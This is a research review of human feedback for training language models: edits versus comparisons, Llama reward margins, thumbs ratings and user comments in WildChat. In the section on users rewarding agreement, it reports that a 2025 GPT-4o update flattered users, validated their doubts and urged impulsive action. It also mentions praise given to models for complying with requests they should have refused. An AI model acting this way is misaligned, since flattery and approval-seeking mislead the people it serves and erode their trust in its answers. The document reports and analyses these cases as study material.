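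The table compares the result with other models. The automatic test checks descriptions for objects that aren't in the image. In the human check, people looked for any kind of invented content in 146 answers. The reasoning score comes from GPT-4, which compared each answer with a reference answer.

| Model | Descriptions with invented objects | Answers with any invented content | Reasoning score |
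|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, the starting model | 50.5% | 74.7% | 97.7 |
| RLHF-V, trained on 1,400 corrections | 12.2% | 55.5% | 91.6 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, trained on 10,000 preference judgements | 38.1% | 72.6% | 111.4 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% | 106.7 |

RLHF-V's answers contained far fewer invented objects than those of its starting model, Muffin, and slightly fewer than those of GPT-4V, a much stronger model from OpenAI. But more than half of its answers in the human check still contained something invented. The share of answers with invented objects in that check fell from 33.6 to 21.9 per cent, which matches the paper's headline figure of a 34.8 per cent reduction. RLHF-V scored lower than Muffin on reasoning but higher on ordinary conversation.

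The corrections produced only part of the improvement. The researchers also trained the model on a human-labelled set of questions about images, and stopped cropping the training images because cropping can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions. They report that the extra questions alone significantly reduced invented content.

The comparison with LLaVA-RLHF is even weaker evidence that 1,400 corrections are worth more than 10,000 preference judgements. The two systems started from different models, and the comparison counts annotated answers instead of hours of annotation. Correcting several passages in an answer presumably takes longer than choosing between two answers. A fairer test would train one copy of Muffin on corrections and another on comparisons, using the same amount of annotators' time for each.

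Corrections may also introduce superficial features. If most edits delete something, the corrected version will usually be shorter than the original, and the model could learn to write short answers instead of accurate ones. Editors who rephrase correct passages, as the translators did, bring back the random variation in wording that the method is supposed to remove. Asking annotators to change only what is false reduces this second problem, but some edits will still shorten the text, because a false statement such as the bridge summary's date can only be deleted when the correct information isn't available.

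### What editors miss or cannot fix

According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), methods for teaching robots through corrections have assumed that people correct a robot only when it departs significantly from the goal, and that they can accurately tell whether a correction is necessary. Similar assumptions would have failed with Kreutzer and colleagues' translators, who edited nearly every sentence but still missed mistakes. In one sentence, the machine had changed the program name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the wrong name stayed in the edited version. The researchers suggest that translators miss such mistakes when the sentence has more obvious ones to fix.

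The harm from a missed mistake depends on the training method. A model trained to imitate the edited sentence learns to write "Caboano". In a comparison between the original and the edit, the wrong name appears in both, so its effect largely cancels out. This is a reason to prefer comparisons when editors are likely to miss mistakes, even though imitation is simpler and avoids the trouble that CH-Wang and colleagues had with DPO on small edits.

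An edited text can keep mistakes from the draft, but staying close to the draft also has advantages for training. This may be why Chen and colleagues' model learned more from minimally corrected programs than from official solutions. Small edits help less when the draft's overall structure is bad. If the bridge summary were about the wrong part of the article, deleting the date would make it more accurate but not much more useful, and the edit would not give a learner an example of a good summary.

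An edit adds proportionally less time when reading takes most of the time, as with the long answers that Wu and colleagues' annotators corrected. For a single sentence, a choice might take only seconds, so writing a correction is relatively slow. The translation results suggest marking the mistakes instead, but they don't include comparisons, so they can't show whether choosing between two translations would have been a better use of annotators' time than marking or correcting one.

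An editor must also be able to produce something better. Most people who can see a picture can correct a description of it, but Kreutzer and colleagues' translators saw isolated lines of text without the speaker's video. From the text alone, they couldn't tell whether "I am a nomadic artist" required the masculine or feminine form in German, so they kept the machine's masculine one, which was wrong.

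In other tasks, such as teaching a robot to do a backflip, people can recognise a better result but can't produce one. Coactive learning requires an edit to improve the output only slightly. People who can't make even a slight improvement may still be able to mark what is wrong. When the translators could choose, their most common reason for marking a word was that it took less effort than finding the right replacement.

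## Feedback in deployed language models

Developers of widely used chatbots have also collected corrections, mostly to supplement comparisons. Meta describes this practice in its papers on the Llama models.

### Graded choices and edited answers

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used comparisons because they let it collect the widest variety of prompts, a reason that has little to do with how much a model learns from each one. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and graded their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons. It stopped collecting human-written example answers at 27,540, after finding that the model's own answers were often about as good.

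Earlier projects had made little use of preference strength in training. Bai and colleagues, for example, used it only to leave out the weakest preferences, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents. Meta put the grade into the reward model's loss as a margin m:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Suppose the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected one's. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1, it is 0.69, the same as for two equal rewards without a margin, so training keeps widening the gap. Pairs with a stronger preference get a larger margin, so the loss reflects how strong the preference was as well as which answer was chosen.

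Meta reports that the margin helped most on pairs with a clear difference. Its reward models were also much more accurate on such pairs:

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model, helpfulness test | Safety model, safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Annotators also agreed less often on similar answers, so some of the models' errors in the lower rows probably reflect that disagreement.

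In the safety data, annotators also recorded whether each of the two answers was safe. Meta used this feature label to exclude every comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer safer answers.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew, and trained only on pairs graded "better" or "significantly better". Stiennon and colleagues, however, had found that for summaries, training on hesitant judgements worked better than discarding them.

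Llama 3's annotators could also improve the answer they had chosen, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. The reward model was then trained to rank the edited answer above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. When an annotator wrote an instruction, the reward model was therefore trained on the resulting answer, not on the instruction itself. The paper says that "a portion" of the preference data included an edited answer, but its description of the data doesn't say how much.

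Tasks that used tools, such as a search engine, needed more detailed feedback because one reply could involve several steps. Annotators compared two versions of each message, and if both had major problems, they edited one. The conversation continued from the chosen or edited message, so a mistake in one step didn't affect later ones. For programming, much of the written feedback came from software. When a program failed a test, Llama 3 received the error message and tried again. In about 20 per cent of cases, the model corrected a solution that was wrong at first.

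Some later projects asked people for reasons but didn't train on them. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators chose between two long reports and explained each choice in one to three sentences. The researchers used these explanations only for auditing and quality control. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gave annotators six grades of preference and the option "neither response is valid", which an ordinary comparison lacks. The researchers removed every pair for which at least one annotator picked that option. They kept the three judgements that agreed most out of the three to five on each remaining pair, which also removed some honest disagreement.

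Written criteria have had a larger role in evaluation and in instructions to language models that label data. For *ProfBench* (2025), a test of professional tasks, experts wrote criteria for each task, justified them and said how important each one was. They then marked whether each answer met each criterion and briefly explained why. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models compared answers using nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples. People's reasons can thus affect many comparisons made only by models.

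### When users reward agreement

Users of a deployed chatbot can also give feedback, often by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

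OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so these ratings are often useful. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the new reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

This can happen even if the original reward works properly. Suppose that reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while 60 per cent of the users who click would approve of the frank answer and 75 per cent of the flattering one. If approval counts half as much as the original reward, the frank answer scores higher, 1.10 to 1.075. If it counts equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.45 to 1.40. OpenAI doesn't give the real weights in its account, but it says the changes together weakened the main reward,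 which had kept sycophancy in check.

Besides adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to training, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It reports no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs feedback, so outsiders cannot tell how much that feedback contributed. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI more generally blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

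The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

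A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user liked an answer because it was correct or because it was flattering. Asking for a reason might not have solved this, since a flattered user could sincerely call the answer insightful. Users also click soon after reading, before they know how the advice turns out. The testers' vague comments were more useful here because the testers were judging the model's behaviour, not whether they had enjoyed a particular conversation.

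### Comments in the middle of a conversation

Many users say what is wrong with an answer without anyone asking them to. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for such comments in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o sort the users' messages:

| Message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
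| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Not counting praise, feedback appeared in about 36 per cent of the messages after the first, and in 83 per cent of those after the fifth turn. These messages averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for first requests.

The estimates depend heavily on who does the counting and what they count as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. When they tested GPT-4o-mini on whole conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged were false alarms. Jin and colleagues used a stronger model and different categories, so their error rate may be lower, but these results are a reason to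 treat automatic counts as rough.

Praise was rare in both studies and could be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused, and some did so to encourage it to go further. Training a model to repeat praised responses would reinforce this compliance.

The users in these collections are also unusual. WildChat's users got free access to the chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations. The other collection that Liu and colleagues used, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a site where people go to test models. The logs don't show why someone stopped writing. They may have been satisfied, or they may have given up.

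### Training on what users wrote

Jin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B revise answers in response to users' comments, then trained it with DPO to prefer each revision to the original. They also gave it a summary of each user's preferences, based on that user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's o3 compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking into account what each user seemed to want. The model won 32.5 per cent of these comparisons before training and 52.0 per cent after.

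The comments accounted for less than a third of this gain, since a model trained on new answers written without them won 46.3 per cent. On AlpacaEval, which doesn't involve particular users, the two methods scored almost the same (35.2 and 34.7 per cent). Scheurer and colleagues had likewise found that most of the apparent benefit of comments on summaries came from asking for a second draft.

The comments may have helped less because users wrote them about ChatGPT's answers. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers. A complaint about a ChatGPT answer could therefore end up attached to a Llama answer without that fault.

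Liu and colleagues had less success. They used GPT-4o-mini to write better answers to requests from the logs, then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate those answers. The table shows results with WildChat data on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. GPT-4 scored the answers, and higher scores are better.

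| What the model imitated | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Revisions that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst results of the three training methods on WildBench, where Vicuna did worse than with no training. With LMSYS data, using the complaints improved MT-Bench scores only for Vicuna.

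Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are clear and complete, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) contains an example that shows how this could happen. Someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A model that learns to give the vegan recipe in response to the first message learns to treat one person's diet as a general rule. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model judge which real comments would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, and it accepted only 47.9 per cent. A human annotator marked 86 per cent of the model's decisions as correct.

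Jin and colleagues' model could use the summary of each user's preferences to distinguish personal wishes from general ones. Jin and colleagues also discarded every revision that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality data. Without this filtering, the gain in the user-based test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments suggest that the reward model could score some of the most useful corrections too low, and the filter would then discard them.

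### A better answer that loses the comparison

Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined whether comments fail to help or the usual tests fail to detect their benefit. They started with 500 difficult requests, mainly about programming, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all, with a different kind of mistake in each: a reversed cause and effect, a missing crucial detail, a swapped name or number, or an inverted logical condition. For example, an instruction to delete inactive users' accounts could become an instruction to delete everyone's.

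Gemini also wrote a short comment, in the style of a hurried user, explaining how to fix each mistake. A second set of 1,000 examples used real comments from open conversation datasets, keeping only comments that seemed relevant to other users too.

Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each faulty answer, once with the comment and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the revisions in two tests. In one, it saw the comment and decided whether a revision had fixed the problem. In the other, it compared the two revisions without seeing the comment.

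| Mistakes and reviser | Fixed with comment | Fixed without | Judge preferred revision with comment | Judge preferred revision without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, larger model | 95.6% | 86.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Planted, smaller model | 80.8% | 49.2% | 51.2% | 34.3% |
| Real comments, larger model | 89% | 70% | 32.5% | 55.4% |
| Real comments, smaller model | 53% | 26% | 35.0% | 51.8% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. (For the smaller model and planted mistakes, the paper's text gives fix rates of 77.9 and 42.7 per cent. The figures above come from its tables.)

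Comments led to more fixes in all four rows, but in three of them the judge preferred the revisions made without comments. The judge may have been right, because the larger model often fixed the problem with or without the comment, and the revision without it might have been better in other respects. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where only the revision with the comment had fixed the problem. For planted mistakes, the judge picked the fixed version 54.6 per cent of the time with the larger reviser and about 81 per cent with the smaller one. For real comments, the figures were 34 and 54 per cent.

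The smaller model's planted mistakes were the exception because the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was much more capable than the reviser, Qwen. The judge easily saw many mistakes that Qwen could not find without help, while the mistakes that Gemini 3 Flash missed were more likely to be hard for the judge too. When Qwen judged its own revisions, its accuracy fell to 67.6 per cent.

Another test supports this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's revisions where only one fixed the planted mistake. It chose the fixed revision 87.7 per cent of the time when it had been able to fix the mistake itself, and 72.2 per cent of the time when it had needed the comment. A model is thus less reliable at judging fixes for the mistakes that it most needs a person to point out.

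The judge's accuracy also depended on how much else differed between the two answers. At least 96 per cent of the time, it preferred o3's original answers to the corrupted copies, which differed from them in little besides the mistake. Two separate revisions also differ in wording, layout and detail, which can distract from a mistake. Revisions made without comments contained a larger share of stylistic changes, and the researchers think the judge favoured those changes. Hosking and colleagues found a similar weakness in people, who missed more factual errors when an answer sounded confident.

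The researchers also varied how much the comment said, using 400 of the planted mistakes for each of the two shorter kinds:

| What the comment said | Fixed by larger model | Fixed by smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A comment that said only "wrong", much like a thumbs-down, helped, but for the smaller model a full explanation produced about three times the gain. This is unusually direct evidence for richer feedback, because the task and the mistakes stayed similar while the detail of the comment changed. However, the comments were always correct, and real users can misidentify mistakes.

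The results for real comments are less certain. When people checked whether revisions had addressed the planted mistakes, their agreement with the judge was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For real comments it was only 0.24, so the table's last two rows, and the selection of cases where one revision should have won, may contain many errors. People did not check the comparisons between revisions, because the annotators found them too difficult. The experiments also involved no training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect training to show the same pattern, and speculate that users supply information the models don't already have, but they tested neither idea.

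Their explanation only partly accounts for Liu and colleagues' results. In that study, a reward model compared revisions that used the complaint with new answers written from scratch. It preferred the revisions 19 per cent of the time when it saw only the original request, and 48 per cent when it also saw the complaint. Hiding the complaint put the revisions at a disadvantage, but they did no better than the new answers even when the model could see it.

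A comparison can therefore miss the benefit of a comment even when the revision fixes the fault the comment described. The effect was milder when people judged Scheurer and colleagues' summaries, where comments did more to fix the stated fault than to make people prefer the revision. Checking only whether the fault is gone can overstate the benefit, since a revision can follow a comment that was mistaken or that mattered to only one user. Researchers know the right answer when they plant the mistakes themselves, but with real comments someone still has to decide whether the user was right.
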